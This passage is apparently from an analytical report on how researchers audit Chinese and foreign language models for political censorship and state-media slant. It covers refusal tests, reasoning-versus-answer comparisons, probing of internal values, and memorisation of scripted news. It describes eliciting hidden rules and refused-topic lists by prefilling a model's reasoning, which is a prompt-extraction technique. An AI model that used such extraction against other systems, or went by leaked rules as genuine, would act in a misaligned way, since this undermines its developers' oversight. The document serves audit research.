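The timing also fits a response to regulation, since the version of ChatGLM tested predates the Interim Measures of August 2023 and refused least of the four Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may explain its openness.

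Their test does not separate the effects of training from those of filters either. They used programming interfaces, where a filter outside the model can return a stock apology that counts as a refusal. Each conversation also contained all the questions, so one refusal may have made later ones more likely. Randomizing the order spreads this effect across the questions but does not remove it.

Foreign models have also become a less reliable baseline. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Of the answers from Mistral Medium, a French model, 69 of 70 in Chinese denied that camps exist in Xinjiang, while none of the ten in French and English did. No Chinese regulator required these denials, so an official answer alone does not show that a company trained its model to please the state. A tester should include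 several foreign models and report each separately.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Testers can often read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for material that DeepSeek-R1 included in its reasoning but left out of its answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles and asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own interface, to comment on each as a social issue in China.

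Only 12 topics produced no answer. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. For the others, Qiu and colleagues calculated a relevance score:

relevance = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

If all four words of a topic appear in the reasoning but only one appears in the answer, the score is 25. The score was zero on 72 topics (11 percent), because the reasoning mentioned the topic and the answer used none of its words. These topics outnumbered outright blocks six to one, so a tester who counted only errors would have missed most of what the score detected.

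An answer could score zero without any suppression, for example by discussing "the epidemic" when the topic was "COVID-19". Qiu and colleagues therefore needed harmless topics for comparison, but they used only 20, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, and none scored zero. Even if harmless topics scored zero just as often as sensitive ones, there would be a nearly 10 percent chance that none of the 20 would do so (0.889^20). The harmless prompts also left out the words "in China". Median scores were lower for the sensitive topics, by more than chance would readily explain, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

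Qiu and colleagues next gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated the output as the answer R1 ought to have given. R1's actual answers often lacked words that appeared in V3's, including "government" and "transparency" but also "review", "suggestion", "improve" and "objective". The last four may have appeared because V3 received the reasoning as a bare prompt and sometimes reviewed it instead of answering the original question. V3 also comes from the same company and presumably had similar political training. These problems make this part of the audit much weaker evidence than the 72 zeros.

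Even a clear omission could come from outside the model, because DeepSeek's servers could have replaced the answer after R1 finished reasoning. Asking a downloaded copy of R1 about the 72 topics would show whether this had happened.

A model is also not always franker in its reasoning than in its answer. In the Taiwan test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, R1 wrote in its reasoning that it had to convey the "core position of the One China principle". In such a case, comparing the reasoning with the answer would show nothing missing from the answer.

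### Running the model without the company's filters

If a downloaded model refuses a question when run without added instructions or filters, the refusal must come from the model's parameters. Naseh and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 this way in *R1dacted*. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that they found R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed into models distilled from it (existing smaller models trained on R1's output).

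Qiu and colleagues note that Naseh's group found far more censorship in distilled models built on Qwen than they found in R1, using similar topics. They suggest that DeepSeek's own interface may be more permissive. But they counted only errors and blank responses as outright blocks, so they would not have counted a polite apology from R1. The two rates may differ mostly because the studies used different definitions.

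A refusal in a distilled version of Qwen may also come from Alibaba's original training rather than from R1. DeepSeek made distilled versions of Meta's Llama too, and a refusal in those is much more likely to come from R1.

Comparing related models can also show at which stage of training the control entered. China Media Project tested models from ten companies for *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. The report describes R1-Zero as almost free of official guidance and R1-0528 as having some of the most. DeepSeek developed both from the same base model, but trained R1-Zero without sample answers to imitate. If the official positions came only from the initial training text, R1-Zero should repeat them too. The difference between the models points to later training on preferred answers, although the report gives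 only an impression of them, without counts.

A hosted service is sometimes less strict than the model's weights alone. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi-K2-Thinking the same questions on Hugging Face, where it had no internet access, and on Kimi's international website, where it did. On Hugging Face, the model mostly repeated official positions. On the website, it gave balanced answers about freedom of religion, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. When asked there about Xinjiang and China's reputation, it began to draw on foreign sources, then stopped and showed a refusal. The website had a filter that the downloaded model lacked, but it also had a web search that improved some answers, so a tester has to switch the search off to isolate the filter's effect.

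Other results suggest that political training in open weights is common. Mistral also offers Zhipu's GLM model, and Mendès France found propaganda or a refusal in 64 percent of GLM's answers in Chinese and 47 percent in English. Because Mistral serves the model, Zhipu's own filters are unlikely to be the cause. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* presents figures from Interpretic AI, which put Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B and used a language model to judge the answers. It counted 98 of 113 sensitive answers as censored. Interpretic did not name the judging model, and it benefits from a high figure because it publishes an altered version of Qwen3.8-27B. It also counted more than refusals as censorship, so the result does not show that Qwen refuses more than DeepSeek did in Pan and Xu's test.

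Small choices in the test set-up can change the results. Colville and colleagues warn that the reseller OpenRouter may switch between suppliers without notice, and that compressed copies of a model sometimes give official answers that another developer had trained out of it. They recommend starting a new conversation for every question, fixing the randomness settings and repeating each question. They asked a question three times if they doubted the first answer, but three attempts can easily miss a full answer that the model rarely gives.

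### Looking for what the model knows

Those rare full answers can show that a model has learned a fact it usually withholds. CBS News, in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square", but from outside, a model that withholds a fact can look just like one that never learned it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* found that Chinese models often refuse, deflect or make false claims about sensitive topics but sometimes answer correctly, so ignorance doesn't explain their failures on those facts. The paper selected questions that Qwen3-32B answered both falsely and correctly, so it cannot show how often Qwen fails to answer because it never learned the fact.

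Researchers can also record the internal values that a downloaded model computes as it processes sensitive questions and control questions, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A large model produces thousands of values at each stage, so with only 200 questions a classifier can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even groups chosen at random. Researchers should therefore test the classifier on sensitive topics that were absent from its training. If a classifier trained on Tiananmen and Tibet also picks out questions about Falun Gong, the model probably has a general representation of political sensitivity.

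That still would not show that the model uses this information when it refuses. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the internal values and see whether refusals appear or disappear while answers to control questions stay the same. Developers have published altered Chinese models that refuse much less, which supports the view that the refusals are stored in the parameters, but these models often still give official answers. Finding the mechanism would not show who, if anyone, intended the behavior, since a model could also have learned it from another model's output.

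### A model's account of its own instructions

A more direct approach is to get a model to write out its rules. China Media Project asked Qwen3 "What is China's international reputation?" and supplied the first sentence of the model's reasoning, which mentioned its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and ended with the number 1 to start a list. Qwen3 then wrote five rules: keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements, avoid criticism, use specific examples and answer in English. Repeated runs gave the same list.

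This should not be treated as a leaked document, because a language model continues the text it receives with something likely to follow, and the opening here already implied that rules about China existed. The fifth rule suggests that Qwen3 was making up rules to suit the question, since Alibaba is unlikely to train a model meant for Chinese users to discuss China only in English.

The comparison with other countries is better evidence. When China Media Project replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules Qwen3 wrote called for neutral and objective answers. So Qwen3 had learned something particular about China, either from Alibaba's sample answers or perhaps from news articles about how Chinese chatbots behave. Giving the same opening to a foreign open-weight model would help distinguish these explanations. If that model also wrote that answers about China must be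 positive, Qwen3's rules would be weak evidence about Alibaba's training. China Media Project reported no such test, and it cautioned that the method is still new.

The supplied sentence may also change the answer. The glowing reply that China Media Project quotes closely matches one in *Guided Intelligence*, which Qwen3 wrote after listing the rules. A model that has just written "avoid any negative or critical statements" will probably avoid them. However, Colville and colleagues report that several Qwen models answered the question in overwhelmingly positive terms. The answers themselves are stronger evidence than the list of rules.

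Can Rager and David Bau used a similar technique to make DeepSeek-R1-0528 list the topics it would not discuss. According to China Media Project, the model gave a completely different list in Chinese, so neither list can be complete. A tester can still use such lists as leads, asking ordinary questions about each listed topic, along with control questions, to see which ones the model really refuses.

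A model on a hosted service may have hidden instructions. If it produces the same text word for word in many new conversations, even when the requests are worded differently, the text is more likely to be genuine. The tester can then give that text to a downloaded copy of the model and check whether its answers become more like the hosted service's.

Hidden instructions can change a model's answers. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI added a sentence placing the model inside a company in a particular country. Telling models that they were deployed in the United States generally made their answers less favourable to China. If a hosted service and a downloaded copy give different answers, a tester should therefore consider hidden instructions as well as filters.

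### Counting official answers

Refusal rates don't count answers that repeat the state's position, so several tests from 2026 sort answers by their content. The German company Aleph Alpha asked six Chinese models 967 questions on sensitive subjects. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17 to 41 percent of answers were balanced, depending on the model. The rest repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused.

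Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments as an alternative to foreign systems, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Other models' scores help show how strict its judge was. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70 percent of the time and Mistral Small 92 percent. Since an American model failed 30 percent of the time, some of the Chinese models' failures may also be unrelated to Chinese rules, but the gap is still wide.

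Tests also differ in what they count as an official answer. Vals AI counted both agreement with official positions and praise of the Chinese government from what it calls a Western liberal-democratic perspective. The Taiwan test required an answer to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, so a neutral summary of the dispute could fail. When Vals AI forced models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what response was expected.

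The evidence conflicts on which language brings out more official answers. Ozerov found that most models were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and that the differences were much larger for Chinese models. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, the Taiwanese legislator Ju-Chun Ko found the reverse for three Chinese models on questions about Taiwan, and suggests that developers may have deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners.

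Ko's evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and only one in English, which it also passed in Chinese. If language made no difference, the four questions it passed in only one language would all be passed in the same language 12.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.5^4). The article gives 4.6 percent, but it used an approximation that is unreliable for so few cases. The other two models' scores in Chinese and English differed by one question each. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional script, which might lead a model to answer as if for a reader in Taiwan.

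In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, Qwen also gave a more guided answer to one question in English than in Chinese or Danish. Exceptions like this are a good reason to test several languages, but the broader Vals AI test is better evidence of which way answers usually differ between languages.

CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On sensitive subjects, Kimi switched to Chinese Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. A filter can block an answer or show a prepared one, but it does not ordinarily add Chinese foreign policy to a reply about another country, so these official answers look much more like the result of training that has spread to related subjects.

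Training may also control answers about breaking news better than the forecast assumed. In July 2025, during a scandal over hundreds of children with lead poisoning, Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek what had happened. The chatbot answered that the government was already investigating and that its priority was to protect people's lives and health. That reply would suit almost any scandal, so a model could have learned it in training long before this one. But the test used a live chatbot, so the company could instead have prepared the text or supplied it through a search.

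Developers also have ordinary technical reasons to teach their models some official positions. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes CMMLU, a widely used Chinese test of general knowledge with a section on "security study" alongside subjects such as literature and traffic rules. If the official position is the answer marked correct on a test question, a developer who trains a model for a high score will teach it that position whether or not a regulator checks.

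### Protest and criticism

The fourth prediction was that companies would suppress questions about mobilisation more than criticism. Pan and Xu found the most refusals on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and then protests and associations. Questions about leaders and policies produced very few. (This also counts against the idea that a leader's name is enough to trigger a block, at least on those interfaces.)

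The ranking resembles the platform record but does not test the prediction. The category for protests and associations also includes individual journalists and lawyers. The questions about leaders were neutral requests for information, so there was no criticism to compare with protest. All the questions date from June 2023 and concern past events.

Qiu and colleagues report that most of the omitted topics criticised the government or called for collective action. They do not give the separate counts for the two that are needed to test the prediction. None of their environmental topics showed censorship by their measures, even though pollution has often led to street protests in China, but the study included only 15 such topics.

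One pair of questions in *Guided Intelligence* comes closer. DeepSeek refused to explain in English how anonymous groups could organise cross-border protests. When the question left out the word "anonymous", DeepSeek offered a few suggestions and a reminder to obey local laws. The wording of a request for help with organising therefore affects the answer, but again there was no matching question that criticised the government.

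A proper test would ask about the same current event in both ways, with questions of similar length and tone. It would also need a foreign model, because many models are cautious about helping to organise anything that might be illegal. The quantity to measure is

(protest refusals − criticism refusals) in the Chinese model − (protest refusals − criticism refusals) in the foreign model

If the Chinese model refuses 50 percent of protest questions and 30 percent of critical ones, and the foreign model refuses 10 and 2 percent, the effect is 20 − 8, or 12 percentage points. The prediction remains open until somebody runs such a test.

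### Are refusals giving way to official answers?

The fifth prediction was that evasive or official answers would gradually replace visible refusals. The evidence as of October 2026 partly supports it. In 2023, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of Pan and Xu's questions and Ernie Bot refused 32 percent. Ozerov found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. But the two tests used different questions and covered mostly different companies, so their results do not measure a trend.

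Refusals may rise in one version of a company's model and fall in a later one. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen killings, while Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, and its refusals often used the language of official statements. Refusals seem to have become rare by the time Ozerov tested Qwen3.8 Max.

DeepSeek appears to be moving the other way, towards refusals. Its R1 model, from early 2025, ranks first in Ozerov's chart of answers favourable to China, but its latest model often refuses. Jarvis AI reports a similar result from Aleph Alpha's test, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. If inspectors strictly enforced the 5 percent ceiling on needless refusals, a company would have to be careful about refusing this often, though many of the questions may be ones it should refuse under the standard.

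Some of the decline elsewhere may also come from franker answers, which would count against the prediction. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, the model said yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. None of these tests followed one company's models through every version, so they cannot show how much of the decline came from franker answers and how much from official ones.

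For now, the prediction looks right for several companies and wrong for DeepSeek. Even where it is right, it deserves little credit, because the rules already suggested the same result.

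## Testing for influence through training data

An American developer has no duty to follow Chinese content rules, but its model learns Chinese from text that Chinese censors and propaganda officials have already shaped. Suppose people have written 100 web pages about an event, 60 critical of the government and 40 supportive. If censors delete 50 of the critical pages, a developer who collects the rest gets 10 critical pages out of 50, or 20 percent. If censors instead delete nothing and the state publishes 200 more supportive pages, the developer gets 60 critical pages out of 300, also 20 percent. A model trained on either collection will probably write about the event in a mostly supportive way, and a tester can't tell from the slant of its answers whether deletion or flooding caused it.

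### An early warning from two encyclopedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) studied this effect in language tools much simpler than a chatbot. They compared Chinese Wikipedia, which the Great Firewall blocks, with Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. Baike reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register under their real names. On subjects such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident" or on the activist Wu'erkaixi, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create such pages, the site returned an error. They could not tell how many other pages were missing because of censorship, which only an internal list would show.

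Blocking Wikipedia also reduced how much people wrote for it. Yang and Roberts cite research on a block in 2005, after which even editors outside the mainland contributed less, apparently because they had lost readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike was 16 times larger than Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made it attractive to developers as training data.

Other researchers had used the same program to turn each encyclopedia into word embeddings, lists of numbers that place a word close to words used in similar contexts. Yang and Roberts measured whether political words were closer to favourable or unfavourable ones. In simplified form, the measure is

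association = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

If "democracy" has a similarity of 0.3 to "stability" and 0.1 to "chaos", its association is 0.2. If the similarities are swapped, it is −0.2. The two encyclopedias produced significantly different associations for democracy, freedom, collective action and historical events in China. Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings to train a program that rates news headlines as positive or negative. The two programs rated headlines on these subjects differently, although both had learned from the same headlines.

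The headline test shows that the choice of encyclopedia matters, but not how much of the difference comes from censorship, since the two encyclopedias also have different writers and readers.

### State text in an open collection

Five years later, Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models that includes nearly 190 million documents in Chinese. They searched for text from about 423,000 newspaper articles, not counting duplicates, that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and from about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

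They compared documents by their sequences of five consecutive words, using cosine similarity, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. For example, a web page with 100 different sequences and a news article with 400 match if they share at least 40 (40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2). About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, 3.28 to 23.98 percent matched, depending on the term. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

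Two research assistants checked a sample of the pairs. Among those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6 percent involved copying and the other 94.8 percent. Even if the lower figure applied to every match, the overall rate would be about 1.4 percent. But most matched documents share only some passages with the state text, and a page that quotes a speech to attack it could also match.

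Waight and colleagues also report that matched documents are 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison counts state text wherever somebody has copied it, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who excluded every known official site would therefore keep most of the copied text.

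### What models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so nobody outside can search it. But a model can sometimes recite text that it saw many times in training. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the reply with the real ending:

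normalised edit distance = characters to add, remove or change ÷ length of the longer text

A score below 0.4 counted as memorised, so a ten-character ending could have three wrong characters and still count. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. Judging by the published examples, many of those other phrases were website boilerplate, such as copyright notices.

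Slogans appear in all kinds of documents, so a model that can complete one was not necessarily trained on a scripted article. The researchers therefore took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. Together, the five models completed 37 different passages.

Some of these are weak evidence, such as Xi's message of condolence to the Russian president after a fire on an aircraft, which follows a standard form and repeats details already given in the first half. A report on an interest rate cut in 2015 provides stronger evidence. Given its opening, GPT-4 continued with the new rates for loans and deposits, 5.1 and 2.25 percent, in almost the original words. It could not have inferred those figures from the style of official announcements, though it could have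 learned them from a commercial site that reprinted the report.

Thirty-seven passages out of 6,499 is less than 1 percent, but the models could still have seen a lot of state text. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model, can recite only about 1 percent of its training data. A failed completion is therefore very weak evidence that a text was missing from the training data, although a successful one is fairly good evidence that the text or a copy of it was there.

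The project's website has results from repeating the phrase test on models from 2026. *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer and larger models, but changes in the method may account for part of the rise. The ending now counts as a match anywhere in the reply, instead of only at the start. This scoring applies to both old and new models, but the new ones could write replies up to four times as long, which gives more chances of a match. Only the new models were told to continue the text without comment.

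### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then trained all three to answer questions, using the same English examples. They used GPT-4o to compare the three versions' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a version that had no extra Chinese training.

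After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but had a smaller effect. The 80 percent measures only how often answers shifted, so a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a reversal. Some answers reversed. When answering in Chinese, the model said China was an autocracy both without extra training and after training on 64,000 ordinary web pages, but said it was a democracy after training on 64,000 scripted articles.

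This experiment is the project's strongest evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the text and kept the rest of the training the same. It is also the part least like how commercial models are made. The scripted version's extra training used only scripted news, whereas CulturaX mixes such text with a great deal else. The scripted news also came late in training, and models tend to be influenced most by what they learned last. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution about the result for these reasons. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, which helps to rule out a quirk of Llama 2 but does not show how much a small share of state text matters. A better test would train two small models from scratch on the same collection, one with the matched documents and one without.

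### The same question in two languages

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most, but it also affected answers in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China. The answers were translated so that the assistants could not tell which language the model had used. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. In a larger test with AI judges, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with questions that real people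 had typed about Xi or the Communist Party.

State media is one of several possible explanations. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave four models 260 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model, so the language of a question affects answers on many subjects besides Chinese politics. People writing in Chinese may also write more favorably about China without any prompting from the state. The questions about other subjects rule out a general tendency for answers in Chinese to be more positive, but not this sort of patriotism.

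In *Model Audit*, the 2026 repeat of this test, all nine models were still more favourable in Chinese. The repeat used a panel of six AI judges and left out any question that a model had refused in either language, which removed nearly a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's Chinese answers about China were judged more favourable than its English ones in only 59 percent of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. A model can therefore be strongly slanted and still show only a small gap between languages. Pan and Xu's comparison of refusals has the same problem.

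### Thirty-seven countries

If patriotism explained the gap, the gap should appear in free countries too. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers, so that one country's media would dominate the text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. Answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English where the press was least free, but about the same or slightly less favourable where it was freest.

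That is good evidence against ordinary patriotism as the explanation, but it is still a correlation. Some of the least free countries, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have little text online, and models may simply write worse in their languages. People there may also praise their rulers out of fear, which would reflect state power but not require any scripted news. And a press freedom score cannot separate the effects of deletion and flooding.

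*Cross-National Audit* repeats the test on 2026 models and finds the same pattern. It again leaves out refused questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent, so their results cover rather different sets of questions.

### A classifier for censored text

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) avoided the problem of comparing two languages by comparing Chinese prompts in the mainland's simplified characters with the same prompts in traditional characters. They asked seven American models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive names and terms and, as controls, 491 random nouns. They asked each question ten times.

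To judge the answers, they trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. They then tried it on news articles and found it 91 percent accurate. It labelled 93 percent of 3,007 state media articles as censored, but also 13 percent of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. If a share s of a model's answers really resembles censored text, the classifier will label as censored

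0.93s + 0.13(1 − s) = 0.13 + 0.80s

If 30 percent of answers in simplified characters and 20 percent in traditional characters truly resemble censored text, the classifier will label 37 and 29 percent as censored. Its errors shrink the real gap from 10 points to 8, but they can't create a gap where none exists, as long as they are equally common in both scripts. The errors matter much more when judging a single answer. If one answer in ten resembles censored text, only about 44 percent of the answers labelled as censored will actually resemble it.

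However, the errors may not be equally common. Ahmed and colleagues converted the traditional characters to simplified ones before classifying the answers, but converting character by character can leave Taiwanese vocabulary unchanged. If such vocabulary is more common in Wikipedia than in Baike, the classifier could be detecting Taiwanese usage instead of an absence of censorship.

When asked in Chinese about sensitive subjects, GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 all gave significantly more censored-looking answers in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Of these four, only Llama did the same for the random nouns, which serve as a check, so its result probably has little to do with censorship. The two Claude models showed the reverse pattern on sensitive subjects, with many censored-looking answers in traditional characters and almost none in simplified.

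The evidence of censorship bias is reasonable for GPT-4o and the Gemini models and poor for Claude. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model they tested showed such bias, which is too strong because they count a significant result on any of several measures, including a difference in refusals in either direction. In total, the models refused more often in traditional characters, which exposure to mainland censorship would be unlikely to cause.

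### Text that is missing

The phrase test and the classifier both look for text that the state approved or added. Deleted text is much harder to detect because a tester needs a copy from before the deletion. Some of the Weibo studies saved such copies, so a tester could take phrases from deleted posts and from surviving posts of the same age and popularity, then compare how often a model completes each kind. But models mostly reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, and few people had a chance to repeat a post that censors removed within a day, so the completion rate might be close to zero for both groups.

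Missing facts are not much easier to interpret. If a model can describe a protest in English but not in Chinese, its training data may have included too little Chinese text about the protest, or its developer may have trained it to avoid the subject. A model trained on English accounts of the protest may also describe it well in Chinese, in which case its answers would not reveal that Chinese accounts had been deleted.

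A developer can also leave out text that was still available. Chinese rules require this in some cases, and Baichuan reportedly dropped questionable sources during the 2025 campaign. Withholding a fact from the training data is a thorough form of control, because no prompt can extract what the model never learned. From outside, such a model may look exactly like one trained on web text that censors had already filtered. Ahmed and colleagues leave deliberate exclusion to future research.

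The Chinese standard might still produce a detectable pattern, because its 5 percent limit makes companies reject whole sources, sports reports included, whereas censors who delete political posts leave the harmless ones alone. A tester could therefore compare how often a model completes sports reports from sources likely to pass the rule and from sources likely to fail it:

(passing − failing) in the Chinese model − (passing − failing) in a foreign model

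If the Chinese model completes 6 percent of the first kind and 1 percent of the second, and the foreign model completes 5 and 4 percent, the gaps are 5 and 1 percentage points, and the result is the difference between them, 4 points. The foreign model is necessary because many newspapers charge for access or block web crawlers. It would be best to test versions of both models from before their training on preferred answers, so that refusals don't interfere.

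Even a clear result would not prove that the developer removed the source on purpose, because the Great Firewall might have stopped the company from collecting it. A list of the sources that the company considered and rejected would show which happened, but researchers cannot get that list from the model.

### State text in foreign models

The sixth prediction was that state text would enter models, including those made abroad, through their training data. State text makes up only 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX but a much larger share of the Chinese text about politics, and extra training on it clearly changed Llama's answers. The memorisation tests suggest that American companies also trained their models on it. The prediction therefore looks right for foreign models, although the size of the effect in commercial ones is unknown.

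This success deserves more credit than most, although Yang and Roberts had already given the warning in 2021. The evidence is much weaker for Chinese models. In Waight and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1 answered 99 percent of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, but political training could explain that even if the text the model was originally trained on had no influence.

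The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence the models. A plan is also unlikely in this case because the scripted articles appeared between 2012 and 2022, when officials were writing for newspaper readers and hardly anyone used a chatbot. The resulting slant in an American model is not censorship by Batke and Edelson's definition, since the state asked the developer for nothing and could not have punished a refusal.

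Governments now have a reason to try to influence chatbots through their training data. One way to watch for this is to repeat the matching on each new open collection of web pages and see whether state text is growing faster than the rest of the Chinese web, particularly on sites with few human readers.

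## Testing what a chatbot retrieves

Whoever controls a chatbot's web search can change its answers without retraining the model or visibly blocking anything. Search engines in China have limited their results for years, and researchers have worked out how to detect it.

### Search engines with approved sites

An empty results page can mean that a search engine censored the query or that nothing matched it, and early studies could not distinguish the two. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) solved this with queries that should always return something. On Baidu, the researchers asked for pages on Chinese commercial sites that did not contain a particular name. The name could trigger Baidu's filter even with a minus sign in front of it to exclude it from the search. Because countless pages matched the query, an empty results page had to mean censorship.

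For some subjects, the search engines returned results only from approved sites, mostly state-approved news outlets. Citizen Lab calls this "soft censorship" and calls returning no results "hard censorship". To detect soft censorship, the researchers searched for pages on microsoft.com that did not contain the name. Microsoft's site was unlikely to be on a list of approved political sources, so if only this query returned nothing, Baidu was enforcing such a list.

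Citizen Lab tested eight platforms, including the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing. It fed them 505,903 keywords from other Chinese products' censorship lists and shortened each censored query until only the trigger was left, which produced more than 60,000 rules. Because these keywords came from existing lists, Citizen Lab also tested the names of 18,863 well-known people from Wikipedia. The platforms censored 1,054 of these names, 449 of them only softly, by restricting the results instead of removing them all. Baidu restricted 219 names, only two of them by returning no results, and Bing restricted 189, all softly. Citizen Lab suggests that companies prefer soft censorship because it is less obvious and gives users less reason to switch to a competitor.

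The number of rules is a poor guide to how much a search engine censors. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing the character for Xi Jinping's surname. Bing had one, but it restricted every query containing that character, including searches for an actress called Xi Xue. Citizen Lab weighted each rule by the number of web pages containing its keywords and found that Bing censored politics and religion more broadly than Baidu.

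The approved lists also differed. Of the 326 sites that appeared in results for restricted names, Bing allowed the same 92 for every name. Baidu mostly used two lists, of 70 and 301 sites, and Sogou used four, the shortest with 13. When a query contained two restricted names with different lists, Baidu and Sogou applied the same list whichever name came first. They apparently stop at the first rule that matches, which lets a tester work out part of the order of the rules. Two companies could ban many of the same phrases by coincidence, but they would be unlikely to put them in the same order, so a shared order would suggest a shared source.

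Citizen Lab also tested text from 16 news feeds as the feeds published it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Weibo restricted searches for "Chinese spy balloon". Knockel and Dirks (2023), in *Chinese censorship following the death of Li Keqiang*, found hard and soft rules after former premier Li Keqiang died that October.

### Why missing pages are hard to notice

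When a chatbot's search is restricted, the user still sees an ordinary answer with working links to real pages. Nothing in the answer shows that other pages were left out, and even a user who notices that the sources are one-sided cannot easily tell why.

State media often have an advantage simply because they are free to read. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American advocacy think tank FDD, cites a finding that 71 percent of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions. Companies also favour their own sites. In the NDSS study, Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu-Chat returned a baidu.com link 45 percent of the time.

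Official sources are also common in answers on harmless subjects. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of generative search engines, the 25 most cited sites received 23.8 percent of all citations. Government websites among those 25 received 33 percent of that share, or about 8 percent of all citations.

The companies could say which sources they exclude, but DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer when Reporters Without Borders asked how they chose their data sources.

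### Asking with search on and off

To find out how search affects a chatbot's answers, a tester should ask each question many times, switching search on or off at random. If the chatbot gives the official account both with and without search, the fetched pages are not needed to explain it.

The tester should record every page the chatbot fetches as well as those it cites. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), Zhen, Liu and colleagues collected 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen. On DeepSeek and Yuanbao, which mark citations in the text, 39 percent of the listed sources never appeared in the answer itself. Even a citation in the text may not reflect what the answer is based on, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026).

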